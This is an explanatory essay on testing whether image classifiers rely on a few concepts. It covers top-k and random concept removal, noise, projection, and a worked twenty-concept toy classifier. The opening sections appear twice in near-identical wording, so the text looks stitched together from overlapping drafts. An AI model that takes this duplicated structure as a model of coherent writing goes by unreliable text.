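# Testing whether a classifier relies on a few concepts: top-k removal, random removal and random noise

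## What the tests ask, and the classifier they are applied to

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "cardinal" or "wardrobe". In between, it computes thousands of numbers, most of which mean nothing to a person. Concept-based explanation is an attempt to describe these numbers in terms people understand, such as "feathers", "crest" or "red head". The explanation is usually a short list of concepts beside the label, and the people who publish it often claim that the classifier returned the label because of those concepts.

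Researchers test that claim by altering the concepts and checking whether the prediction changes. They delete the concepts at the top of the list, delete the same number at random for comparison, or add random noise without deleting anything. The tests are easy to run, but the results are harder to interpret, mostly because "the classifier relies on these few concepts" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not be evidence for another.

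### Concepts, activations and heads

A concept is a unit or direction in a model's representation that somebody has given a human-understandable meaning. A unit is a single number inside the network, and a direction is a particular weighted mixture of many units. A model for bird photographs might have one unit for "red head", one for "crest" and one for "webbed feet". For a photograph of a cardinal, a red bird with a pointed crest, these units might have the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0. These values are concept activations, which measure how strongly each concept is present in a given input.

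The head is the part of the model that turns concept activations into class scores. Often it is linear, which means that it holds one weight for every pair of concept and class, multiplies each activation by its weight, and adds up the products and a constant:

score of a class = constant + (activation of concept 1 × its weight) + (activation of concept 2 × its weight) + …

If the weight from "red head" to "cardinal" is 2, the concept contributes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the cardinal score. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) uses these contributions to decide which concepts to show for an image, and orders them by absolute size so that strong evidence against a class can also be shown.

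A concept can add a lot to one class's score without affecting which class the classifier picks, though, because the classifier picks the class with the highest score. If a red head adds 1.8 to the scores of two red birds, it does nothing to separate them. It therefore often makes more sense to look at the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. With a linear head the margin is also a sum, in which each concept's weight is its weight for the predicted class minus its weight for the runner-up. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) takes this approach to pairs such as beagle and English foxhound. If a concept matters for the choice between two breeds, perturbing it should measurably change the margin between them.

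### Models built on concepts, and concepts found afterwards

Some models are built to use concepts from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revisited an older design in which one part of the model, g, predicts concepts from the input x, and another part, f, predicts the label only from those concepts, giving f(g(x)). They trained g on examples that people had annotated with concepts. Their bird classifier used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. It predicted 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and fed them into a single linear layer. They also built a model that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Its head was a small multi-layer network, so multiplying a concept's activation by its weight no longer gives its contribution.

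In a bottleneck model, the input affects the label only through the concept values, so anyone can overwrite a value and read off the new prediction. Koh and colleagues caution that setting "bone spur" to zero shows how the model's grade depends on that number, but not whether removing a real spur would help the knee.

The other setting begins with an ordinary, already trained network that has no concepts in its design, so the analyst has to find them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) finds a direction for "striped" by training a linear classifier to separate one layer's activations on photographs of striped things from its activations on random photographs. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents stripes. Later methods do not need hand-picked examples. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*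 (2023) reduces several of these methods to two steps, extracting a dictionary of directions from the network's activations on images of one class and then scoring how much each direction matters to that class.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, warn against confusing bottleneck models with explanations that find concepts in an already trained model. The difference matters for the tests because a bottleneck model replaces the black box and uses its concepts in its computation by design. Concepts found afterwards are part of a description of another model's computation, which can be wrong.

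Some concept-based classifiers are hybrids built on an existing network. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) keeps the network as a backbone and learns a projection onto concepts, followed by a sparse final layer. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written labels. Its system, EZPC, projects both the picture and the label onto the same concepts, multiplies their activations for each concept and sums the products, so the label's activations serve as the weights. In a hybrid, this sum is exact for the new model but only approximate for the original network. The baseline for measuring any intervention must therefore be the output of the same concept-based computation before the intervention, not the original network's output.

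### Four claims that look like one

Suppose an explanation lists "red head", "crest" and "thick beak" for the cardinal. The modest reading is that these three concepts influence the prediction more than those ranked below them. A natural test is to delete concepts in order of importance. *FaCT* (2025) states that the class score should drop more sharply when the importance measure is accurate. An evaluation can easily fail to test the ranking at all. Kumar and Ahuja took a network's own final-layer weights as a perfect explanation of that layer, then replaced the importance scores with random ones and left the concept directions unchanged. One earlier measure of faithfulness still gave the altered explanation a perfect score, because it did not use the importance scores.

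I suspect most readers would take the list to mean something stronger, that a few concepts account for most of the prediction (concentration). A ranking can be correct without concentration if the top concepts contribute only slightly more than the others.

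## What the tests ask, and the classifier they are applied to

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "cardinal" or "wardrobe". In between, it computes thousands of numbers, most of which mean nothing to people. Concept-based explanations try to describe this intermediate computation in terms people understand, such as feathers, a crest or a red head. An explanation is usually a short list of concepts beside the label, and the people who publish it often claim that the classifier chose the label because of those concepts.

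Researchers test the claim that a classifier relies on a few concepts by interfering with its concepts and checking whether the prediction changes. They delete the highest-ranked concepts, delete the same number at random for comparison, or add random noise without deleting anything. The tests are easy to run, but the results are harder to interpret, mostly because the claim can mean several different things, and evidence for one meaning may not be evidence for another.

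### Concepts, activations and heads

A concept is a direction or unit in a model's representation that somebody has given a human-understandable meaning. A unit is a single number inside the network, and a direction is a weighted mixture of many units. A model for bird photographs might have one unit for "red head", one for "crest" and one for "webbed feet". For a photograph of a cardinal, a red bird with a pointed crest, these units might take the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0. These values are called concept activations, and each measures how strongly one concept is present in the input.

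The head is the part of the model that turns concept activations into class scores. Often it is linear, which means that it holds one weight for every pair of concept and class, multiplies each activation by its weight, and adds up the products and a constant:

score of a class = constant + (activation of concept 1 × its weight) + (activation of concept 2 × its weight) + …

If "red head" has a value of 0.9 for an image and its weight to "cardinal" is 2, its contribution to the cardinal score is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) ranks concepts by the absolute value of their contributions to decide which ones to show for an image, so strong evidence against a class can also be shown.

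A large contribution to one class's score may not affect the decision, though, because the classifier picks the class with the highest score. If a red head adds 1.8 to the scores of two red birds, it doesn't help the classifier choose between them. The margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the runner-up's, is therefore often more useful. With a linear head, the margin is also a weighted sum of the concepts, and each concept's weight is its weight for the predicted class minus its weight for the runner-up. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses the margin for pairs such as beagle and English foxhound. If a concept matters for the choice between two breeds, perturbing it should measurably change the margin between them.

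### Models built on concepts, and concepts found afterwards

Some models are designed to use concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revisited an older design, f(g(x)), in which g predicts concepts from the input x and f predicts the label from those concepts alone. They trained g on examples that people had annotated with concepts. Their bird classifier used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and fed 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, into a single linear layer. They also built a model that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing. Its head, f, was a small multi-layer network, so multiplying a concept's activation by a weight no longer gives that concept's contribution.

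A bottleneck model predicts the label only from its concept values, so anyone can overwrite one and read off the new prediction. Koh and colleagues caution that setting "bone spur" to zero shows how the model's grade depends on that value, but not whether removing a real spur would help the knee.

In the other setting, the network has already been trained with no concepts in its design, and the analyst has to find them. To find "striped", for example, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, records the activations that both sets produce in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two. The direction perpendicular to the separating boundary then represents stripes. Later methods don't need hand-picked examples. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance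 Estimation* (2023) shows that several of them follow the same two steps. They extract a dictionary of directions from the network's activations on images of one class, then score how much each direction matters to that class.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, warn against confusing bottleneck models with methods that find concepts in an existing model. The difference matters for the tests. A bottleneck model replaces the black box, so its concepts are part of the computation by design, whereas concepts found in an existing model describe its computation, and the description can be wrong.

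*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a hybrid that keeps an existing network as a backbone and adds a learned projection onto concepts, followed by a sparse final layer. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with written labels. Its system, EZPC, projects both the picture and the label onto the same concepts, multiplies the two activations for each concept and sums the products, so the label's activations serve as the weights. The sum is exactly EZPC's own score, but it only approximates CLIP's. The baseline prediction, against which any intervention is compared, therefore has to be the output of the same concept-based computation before the intervention, not the output of the original network.

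### Four claims that look like one

Suppose an explanation lists "red head", "crest" and "thick beak" as the top concepts for the class "cardinal". At minimum, this means that these three influence the prediction more than the concepts ranked below them. According to *FaCT* (2025), removing concepts should lower the class score more sharply when the importance measure is accurate. Some evaluations don't test the ranking. Kumar and Ahuja treated a network's final-layer weights as a perfect explanation of that layer, then replaced the importance scores with random ones and left the concept directions unchanged. One earlier measure of faithfulness still gave the altered explanation a perfect score because its calculation didn't use the importance scores.

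A list of top concepts can be ranked correctly even if those concepts contribute only slightly more than the rest, but many readers will take the list to show concentration, meaning that a few concepts account for most of the prediction. In EZPC, an average image activates 490 concepts above a small threshold (the median is 190). Ozdemir and colleagues reply that their explanations need only a correct ranking, not sparsity. That seems a fair defence of the ranking, but it leaves open whether the ten concepts shown account for most of the prediction. The count of active concepts does not settle this either, because most of the 490 activations could be tiny.

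A further claim is that the few concepts are sufficient on their own. A subset of concepts is necessary if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if keeping only that subset preserves the prediction. Neither property implies the other. Suppose only two concepts contribute to the margin, the constant is −1.5, and the prediction holds while the margin is positive. If each concept contributes 2, either one alone gives a margin of 0.5, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. If each contributes 1, the full margin is 0.5 and removing either concept lowers it to −0.5, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

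A test also has to specify whether the concepts should preserve only the predicted label or the full output. Kumar and Ahuja tried to rebuild a network's output from simple weighted sums of concepts, with five concepts per class. The best of the seven methods they compared picked the same class as the network for 99.2% of images, but on average it put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes, so its concepts were nearly sufficient for the label but clearly not for the full output.

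A model's accuracy is very weak evidence that its concepts mean what their labels say. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports that bottleneck models given random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as concepts still classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set of everyday object photographs. This can happen because, if the concept layer multiplies the image features by one matrix and the head multiplies the result by another, the two are equivalent to a single matrix. The model can then work as an ordinary linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called.

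Even with sensible names and human annotations, a concept score can depend on something other than the named concept. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, using the bird data, where every photograph of a species usually gets the same concept labels. A model can then get "striped wing" right by recognising the species from any part of the bird. They built a model in which each concept score comes from one small patch of the image, so they could see which patch it used. The patch was close to the correct part 80% of the time for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts, and the model mostly used the head to predict body, wing and tail concepts. Training on labels made separately for each photograph changed these figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

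They also tested a concept embedding model, a variant that stores a vector for each concept as well as the visible score. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept names lowered that concept's score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. But the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. So if deleting the "wing pattern" unit from a bird classifier ruins its prediction, the model does rely on that unit, but it may not rely on the bird's wing.

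### The interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a hard intervention as fixing some of a model's internal variables at chosen values while the rest of the model computes as before. Removal usually means setting activations to zero, which is a hard intervention. Noise belongs to a broader class of interventions in the same work, in which the new value may depend on the old one.

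Top-k removal deletes the k concepts ranked most influential for a prediction. Random removal deletes k concepts drawn at random from a stated pool. Noise insertion adds random Gaussian values to the concept activations without deleting any concepts.

Random removal is included as a control because deletion can itself harm performance. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) notes that a prediction may change after a removal because the concept is missing or because the altered input no longer resembles the training data. It therefore compares deleting the weights tied to an important concept with setting random weights to zero, and only deleting the concept's weights caused a large drop in performance.

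Elsewhere in the literature, "intervention" often means correcting a model's mistakes. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023), an expert corrects concepts that the model got wrong to try to improve its prediction. On the bird data, the expert had to correct 43 concepts chosen at random to halve the error, but only 12 when starting with those the model was least certain about. Removal tests also overwrite concept values, but these counts measure how useful the corrections are, not what the original prediction depended on.

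### A classifier with twenty concepts

With a real network, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so it is hard to judge whether a test's result is correct. A small invented classifier avoids this problem. It has two classes and 20 concepts. For the image used here, every concept has activation 1, so each concept's contribution to the margin equals its margin weight. The constant in the margin is −1.5, so the other class would win by 1.5 if no concepts were present.

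The classifier comes in two versions.

| | Concentrated | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Margin weights | 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and seventeen of 0.05 | twenty of 0.2425 |
| Sum of concept contributions | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Constant | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Margin | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| Share of contributions from the three largest | 82% | 15% |

Both versions predict the same class by the same margin, and converting their scores to probabilities with the softmax function gives that class 96.6% in both. A user who sees only the undisturbed prediction cannot tell them apart. The top three concepts are a reasonable summary of the concentrated version, but picking three in the diffuse version is arbitrary because all twenty are tied.

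For a linear head with 20 concepts, the weights in the table show the difference without an experiment. Real systems may have thousands of concepts, activations that differ from image to image, non-linear heads, and estimated importance scores. Kumar and Ahuja distrust deletion tests in that setting because a highly non-linear network can behave unpredictably on internal states that no real image would produce. The invented head is linear, so its response to any deletion or any amount of noise can be worked out from the weights in the table by addition.

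## Ranking and removing the most influential concepts

Running a top-k removal requires choosing how to rank the concepts, how many to remove and what value to replace them with. Papers differ on all three, so two reports of "removing the top five concepts" may describe quite different experiments.

### Scoring the concepts

With a linear head, the natural score for a concept is its contribution, which is its activation times its weight. A deeper head has no single weight for each concept, so researchers adapt attribution methods first developed to measure how much each pixel of an image matters. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* shows how several of these methods score concepts instead of pixels. The gradient method uses the rate at which the class score rises as a concept's activation rises. Gradient times input multiplies this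 rate by the activation. Integrated gradients also multiplies a rate by the activation, but averages the rate along a path from zero to the actual activations. Occlusion deletes one concept at a time and records how far the class score falls. RISE repeatedly scales all the activations by random factors between 0 and 1, and scores a concept by the average output when its own factor is 1.

On a linear head, most of these methods give the same ranking. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank the concepts by activation times weight. The plain gradient equals the weight, which is the same for every image, so it can rank a concept first even when the concept's activation in that image is 0 and removing it changes nothing.

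*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) scores concepts with Sobol indices, a tool from sensitivity analysis. It also scales the activations by random factors between 0 and 1. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the resulting variance in the output that would remain, on average, if all the other factors stayed fixed. The index includes the concept's interactions with other concepts, which helps with a deep head. A linear head has no interactions, and the index reduces to the concept's squared contribution divided by the sum of all squared contributions. In the concentrated version of the invented classifier, the top three concepts supply 82% of the contributions but would get 99% of the Sobol total. The ranking is the same either way, but a bar chart of the indices would make the classifier look more concentrated than it is.

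Squaring also discards the sign. Suppose three concepts contribute 2, 1 and −1.5 to a margin of 1.5. Removing the top two by absolute value deletes the 2 and the −1.5, which leaves a margin of 1 and the same prediction. Removing the top two by signed value deletes the 2 and the 1, which leaves −1.5 and flips the prediction. An absolute ranking makes sense for a display that should include evidence against a class. A signed ranking is usually better for finding out what a prediction depends on, because deleting evidence against the prediction strengthens it.

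### One image or a whole class, one score or a margin

Researchers can rank concepts for a single image, for a class or for the whole model. Most concept-based methods have ranked them by class, which can hide differences between images. In *A Holistic Approach*, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in about 90% of the images for one network's "lemon" class. An experimenter who follows the class ranking would delete peel texture first even in the remaining images, where a different concept mattered most. The network did badly on some of these, classifying only 40% correctly when the top concept was "a pile of round, yellow objects".

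Whether to rank concepts per class or per image depends on the claim being tested. A claim that the classifier recognises cardinals by their red heads and crests is about a class, so the experimenter should rank the concepts once for the whole class, preferably on different images from those used in the test. A claim that it called a particular picture a cardinal because of the red head needs a ranking for that picture. Results from the two methods are hard to compare, because ranking separately for each image finds the largest contributions each time, so removing the top concepts tends to do more damage.

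The experimenter must also choose whether to rank concepts by their contribution to the predicted class's score or to its margin over another class. If the test counts changed predictions, the ranking should use the margin, because a ranking by class score may start with concepts that support both classes equally.

### How many concepts to remove

A sensible starting value for k is the number of concepts the explanation shows. The total number of concepts also matters, because removing five out of ten is much harsher than removing five out of 500.

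In the concentrated version of the invented classifier, removing the top three concepts lowers the margin from 3.35 to −0.65, which flips the prediction. In the diffuse version, the same removal lowers the margin only to about 2.62. The results look different for other values of k.

| Concepts removed (k) | Concentrated margin | Diffuse margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 3.11 |
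| 2 | 0.15 | 2.87 |
| 3 | −0.65 | 2.62 |
| 10 | −1.00 | 0.93 |
| 14 | −1.20 | −0.05 |
| 20 | −1.50 | −1.50 |

Neither classifier's prediction flips at k = 2, and both flip at k = 14, so counting flips at only one of these values would show no difference between the classifiers. The full curve shows a clear difference, with the concentrated margin dropping sharply within three removals and then barely changing, while the diffuse margin falls in a straight line.

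*A Holistic Approach* summarizes such a curve with a single number, C-Deletion. This is the area under the curve of the classifier's output as concepts are set to zero one at a time, in order of importance. A lower value is better. For the invented classifier, the average height of the margin curve is −0.77 in the concentrated version and 0.93 in the diffuse one.

But the area depends on the ranking as well as the classifier. Removing the concentrated version's concepts smallest first would still leave a margin of 2.5 after 17 removals. In the diffuse version, every order produces the same curve and therefore the same area. Areas are a fair way to choose between rankings of one classifier's concepts, but a lower area on another classifier may only mean that it is more concentrated.

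### What to leave in a concept's place

Most deletion tests set the activation to zero. This is reasonable when zero means the concept is absent, as it usually does for activations that can't be negative. But if the model's designers rescaled every activation to average zero across the dataset, setting one to zero gives the image a typical amount of the concept instead of none.

Replacing an activation with its mean does this on purpose. With a linear head, it lowers the margin by the weight times the difference between the activation and the mean, so only the image's departure from the average counts. Suppose the three large concepts in the concentrated version have a mean activation of 0.5. Replacing them with their means lowers the margin by 2 instead of 4, to 1.35, so the prediction stays the same, whereas zeroing them flips it. Both results are valid, because zeroing tests whether the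 prediction holds without the concepts, and mean replacement tests whether it holds with an average amount of them. The experimenter also has to specify which images the mean covers. Across cardinals alone, "red head" has a high mean, so replacing it would hardly change anything.

When a concept is a direction v in a layer's activations h, and the dot product v·h measures how strongly it is present, there may be no single number to overwrite. The experimenter can instead subtract just enough of v to bring the dot product to zero, which is called projecting the direction out:

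h' = h − (v·h / v·v) v

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, derive this formula as the smallest change that removes the concept. They look for the h' closest to h for which v·h' = 0, so they minimise ‖h' − h‖² + λ(v·h'), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to h' is zero, so 2(h' − h) + λv = 0 and h' = h − (λ/2)v. Substituting this into v·h' = 0 gives λ = 2(v·h)/(v·v), and therefore h' = h − ((v·h)/(v·v))v. Any movement perpendicular to v would make the change larger without affecting the concept.

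Li and colleagues also cover concepts that switch on only above a threshold, with activation max(0, v·h + b). If the concept is off, they leave h unchanged. If it is on, they replace v·h with v·h + b in the numerator, which moves h just far enough to switch the concept off.

Projecting out a concept's direction can give a different result from setting its coefficient to zero. Suppose "red head" is the direction (1, 0), "crest" is v = (1, 1), and an image has coefficients of 2 for red head and 1 for crest, so its activation vector is h = (3, 1). Setting the crest coefficient to zero leaves (2, 0). Projecting out the crest direction subtracts (v·h / v·v)v = (4/2)v = (2, 2), which leaves (1, −1). The two directions overlap, so the projection also removes the part of "red head" that points along "crest". If they were perpendicular, both operations would give the same result.

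### Deleting from every class

Setting a concept's activation to zero removes the concept from every class score. Suppose the score is 5.0 for cardinal and 4.2 for summer tanager (another red bird), and "red head" contributes 1.8 to each. Removing the concept lowers the scores to 3.2 and 2.4, so the cardinal still wins by 0.8. If an experimenter subtracts the 1.8 from the cardinal score alone, the cardinal loses by 3.2 to 4.2, which wrongly suggests that the prediction depended on the red head. This calculation describes a different classifier, in which a red head raises the tanager score but not the cardinal score.

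Deleting a concept everywhere can also give the highest score to a class that was neither the original prediction nor the runner-up. If "red head" has a large negative weight for blue jay, deleting it raises the blue jay score. The experimenter should therefore recompute the margin after each deletion against whichever other class now scores highest.

### When a ranking is provably the best

For concepts in the penultimate layer, whose activations feed the network's final linear layer, *A Holistic Approach* proves that no ranking gives a lower C-Deletion curve than gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion or RISE. The proof uses matroids, structures in which taking the best remaining item at each step also produces the best overall set. The result holds because the class score is a constant plus one contribution per concept, and each contribution stays the same whichever other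 concepts are deleted. Deleting the k concepts with the largest contributions therefore always lowers the score the most, so any ranking that preserves this order is optimal. Sobol indices preserve it when all the contributions are positive, but may not when some are negative.

The proof fails without linearity. Suppose a head computes 2 × (the larger of "crest" and "red head") + 0.5 × "thick beak", and all three activations are 1, which gives a score of 2.5. Deleting "thick beak" lowers the score to 2.0, while deleting either of the others alone changes nothing, so "thick beak" is the most damaging single deletion. But the most damaging pair is "crest" and "red head", because deleting both lowers the score to 0.5. That pair doesn't include "thick beak", so no ranking can be optimal for both k = 1 and k = 2. Occlusion does particularly badly here because it deletes one concept at a time and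 gives both "crest" and "red head" an importance of zero.

Even with a linear head, the theorem covers only one class's score. The same argument works for the margin over a fixed rival class, since that margin is also a sum of contributions, but it can fail if the closest rival changes as concepts are removed. An optimal ranking also doesn't guarantee a steep curve, since the best possible curve for the diffuse classifier is still a straight line with a shallow slope.

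When concepts are ranked by contribution and then deleted from a linear head, the deletion curve is the baseline score minus a running total of the sorted contributions, so the test cannot reveal a mistake in the ranking. It can still measure how concentrated the contributions are and, across many images, show how often a few concepts decide the prediction.

### CRAFT's deletion curves

Fel and colleagues ran their deletion experiment before this theorem existed. Earlier tests removed pixels that an explanation marked as important, but Fel and colleagues removed concepts instead. They took images that a network had assigned to a class, cut them into crops and recorded the activations for each crop. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each crop's activations as a sum of a few directions with non-negative weights. For the class "chain saw", the directions seemed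 to correspond to the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

Researchers tested their importance scores by removing the top concepts, rebuilding the activations from the remaining ones, running the rest of the network and recording the change in the class score. Across more than 100,000 images, the score fell more steeply when they ranked concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV, the gradient-based score from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They report that the Sobol index also kept this advantage for concepts from other matrix factorisations.

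Their argument against gradients is that gradients in neural networks are noisy, and get noisier further from the output. This is decent evidence that Sobol indices rank concepts better than TCAV does, at least by this measure. It is much weaker evidence of concentration, because one curve can be steeper than another while both fall slowly. To judge concentration, we would need to know how far the score falls for a small k, and how far it falls when random concepts are removed instead.

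### The case against deletion tests

Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion tests are unreliable and leave them out of their benchmark. One of their objections is that researchers haven't agreed on how to delete a concept. Of the six tests they list, four edit the image by painting regions grey, filling them in or masking them, one sets model weights to zero, and one, CRAFT's, deletes in concept space. The tests also measure different outcomes, such as accuracy, a single class's score, or the number of classes that lose more than 80% of their accuracy.

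The disagreement matters because a deletion should remove the whole concept and leave the others untouched, and no standard replacement value is guaranteed to do this. Kumar and Ahuja consider it more accurate to average the output over the values a concept could plausibly take, but this requires a lot of computation. A linear head requires much less, because the average score over a concept's values equals the score at its average value.

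Kumar and Ahuja also object that deletion can push a representation off the data manifold, the region where the representations of real inputs lie. The projection example above ended at (1, −1), but many layers pass their outputs through a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so they never produce a −1. A highly non-linear network's response to such values may have little to do with how it classifies real images. Kumar and Ahuja also cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that explanations would hide its dependence on undesirable features.

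Instead, they rebuild the model's output from sums of concepts, weighted by the importance scores, and measure the error. They call this measure SURF. To check it, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the 101 object categories of Caltech-101. They then compared three explanations, which used the network's own weights, random importance scores (the swap described earlier), and random scores with random concept directions. A good measure should report no error for the first and more error as the explanation gets worse.

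SURF was compared with the measures from two earlier explanation methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP. The table gives the average share of probability that each reconstruction put on the wrong classes.

| Measure | Network's own weights | Random importance scores | Random scores and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

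Only SURF gave the expected results. ICE's measure could not detect random importance scores because it doesn't use importance scores. ConceptSHAP's measure rated random concepts as far more faithful than the network's own weights. The measure relies on an extra network, with about a million parameters, trained to convert concepts back into activations. With random concepts, this extra network recovered the predicted class 97.6% of the time. A second version, trained with a different loss, gave errors of about 0.88 in all three conditions.

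This is a convincing case against the two older measures, but none of the three is a deletion test. Kumar and Ahuja argue against deletion because of its known problems with pixels, and don't put a deletion curve through the same check. On the invented classifier, a bad ranking would make the concentrated version's curve visibly shallower, but no ranking would change the diffuse version's curve.

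The off-manifold objection is weak when the experimenter deletes concept activations directly before a linear head. The head applies the same weights to every input, so unusual inputs cannot make it behave unpredictably or mask its dependence on a concept. Removing "crest" from a cardinal may produce a combination that no photograph contains, but the score is still exactly the sum of the remaining contributions and the constant. The choice of replacement value remains a problem, since the prediction flipped under zeroing but survived mean replacement. The objection also applies to tests that edit pixels, because the altered image passes through the whole network before it reaches the head.

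With a deep head, deleting a concept can create a combination of activations that real images don't have, which can make the concept's measured influence misleading. Suppose two concepts A and B always have equal activations in real images, and the head computes the margin as A + B − 5 × |A − B|. For a real image with both activations at 1, the last term is zero and the margin is 2. Deleting B lowers the margin to −4, a fall of 6, but 5 of that comes from a term that is zero for every real image. If the 5 had a plus sign instead, deleting B would raise the margin to 6, and B would seem to count against the class. The knee x-ray grader that Koh and colleagues built also has a non-linear head. Setting "bone spur" to zero while leaving severe joint narrowing in place might give it a combination that rarely or never occurred in training.

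SURF doesn't solve this problem either, because it works only on the final linear layer. Kumar and Ahuja leave intermediate layers to future work. Their alternative is therefore available mainly where the objection that deletion in concept space pushes activations off-manifold is weakest. In intermediate layers, an experimenter can repeat the test with several replacement values and check how far each one moves the activations from those of real images. If the results disagree, the deletion method probably causes at least part of the effect.

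### When removing a concept removes something else

Even with a linear head, the direction that an experimenter removes may not exactly match the concept. TCAV finds a concept's direction by training a linear classifier, called a probing classifier or probe. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that projecting out a probe's direction can destroy information that the model needs for its main task.

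One of their examples is a text classifier that predicts a person's profession, from which someone wants to remove gender. They assume ideal conditions for the probe, in which profession and gender occupy separate parts of the representation and the gender part alone is enough to predict gender perfectly. They prove that even then, a probe trained to maximise the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples will also use the profession features if those features separate the genders among these examples. Tilting the boundary slightly towards profession increases the distance, so training favours the tilt even though it doesn't improve accuracy.

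Projecting out an inaccurate concept direction can also remove information about other concepts. Suppose the first number in h represents profession and the second gender, with h = (1, 3), and the profession classifier depends only on whether the first number is positive. The correct gender direction is (0, 1), and projecting it out gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the predicted profession. If the probe instead learns v = (1, 2), then v·h = 7 and v·v = 5, and the projection gives (−0.4, 0.2). The first number is now negative, so the predicted profession changes even though the classifier never used gender.

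Some removal methods train a new probe after each projection and project again, to remove what the last one missed. Kumar and colleagues prove that later projections can't undo the initial damage, and that enough of them can shrink the whole representation to zero. In their experiments on three text tasks and one synthetic task, projection removed more of the task information as the concept and the task became more correlated, until the classifier was guessing at random. When the original classifier didn't use the concept, projection either lowered its accuracy or made it start using the concept.

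Concepts that matter for a class are usually correlated with it, so a probe for one of them may also pick up other features of the class. If projecting out "crest" sharply lowers a bird classifier's accuracy on cardinals, the classifier may have relied on crests, or the probe's direction may have included other features that distinguish cardinals. The drop shows that something along that direction mattered, but showing that it was the crest requires separate evidence, such as tests on photographs in which the crest varies and the species doesn't.

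## Building a fair random-removal comparison

Random removal measures the damage that deleting any k concepts would do, so only the extra damage from deleting the top k is evidence about those particular concepts. For a fair comparison, the experimenter has to delete the random concepts from the same images and in the same way as the top k.

A removal test can mislead badly without this control. In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) tested six systems that scan video for unusual events such as robberies. They described each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, deleted some of its nodes, and used a generator to rebuild the detector's input from the rest. They trained one version of the generator to push the rebuilt input away from the original whenever important nodes were missing. With this version, deleting the nodes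 that led to an outcome lowered one detector's AUC (a measure of how well it ranks abnormal frames above normal ones) by 42.8 points. Deleting the same number of random nodes lowered it by 13.5 points, so the larger drop is weaker evidence of reliance than it appears. Another detector lost 42.5 points under random deletion and nothing under targeted deletion. The generator was distorting the input after any deletion it had not been trained on.

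A generator trained only to reconstruct its input gave a much clearer result. Targeted deletion lowered the six detectors' scores by 4.2 to 6.8 points, while the effect of random deletion ranged from a 1.1-point loss to a 1.5-point gain.

### The gap that arithmetic guarantees

In an additive head the contributions simply add up, so removing the k largest, c₁ to cₖ, lowers the score at least as much as removing any other k. Removing k random concepts costs k times the mean contribution on average. The expected gap between top and random removal is therefore

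(c₁ + … + cₖ) − k × (mean contribution)

which is positive unless all the contributions are equal. A linear classifier with meaningless concepts and random weights would show a gap too. "Removing the top concepts lowered the score more than removing random ones" is therefore not a finding about such a classifier, if the experimenter ranked the concepts by their contributions to that same score on the same images.

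The size of the gap between top-three and random removal is informative, and so is its effect on decisions. In both versions of the invented classifier, the contributions of the 20 concepts add up to 4.85, so removing three at random subtracts an average of 3 × 4.85/20 = 0.7275. Removing the top three subtracts 4.0 in the concentrated version, a gap of about 3.27. In the diffuse version, removing any three subtracts 0.7275, so there is no gap. The random average alone cannot distinguish the two versions because it depends only on the total contribution, not on how that total is distributed across concepts.

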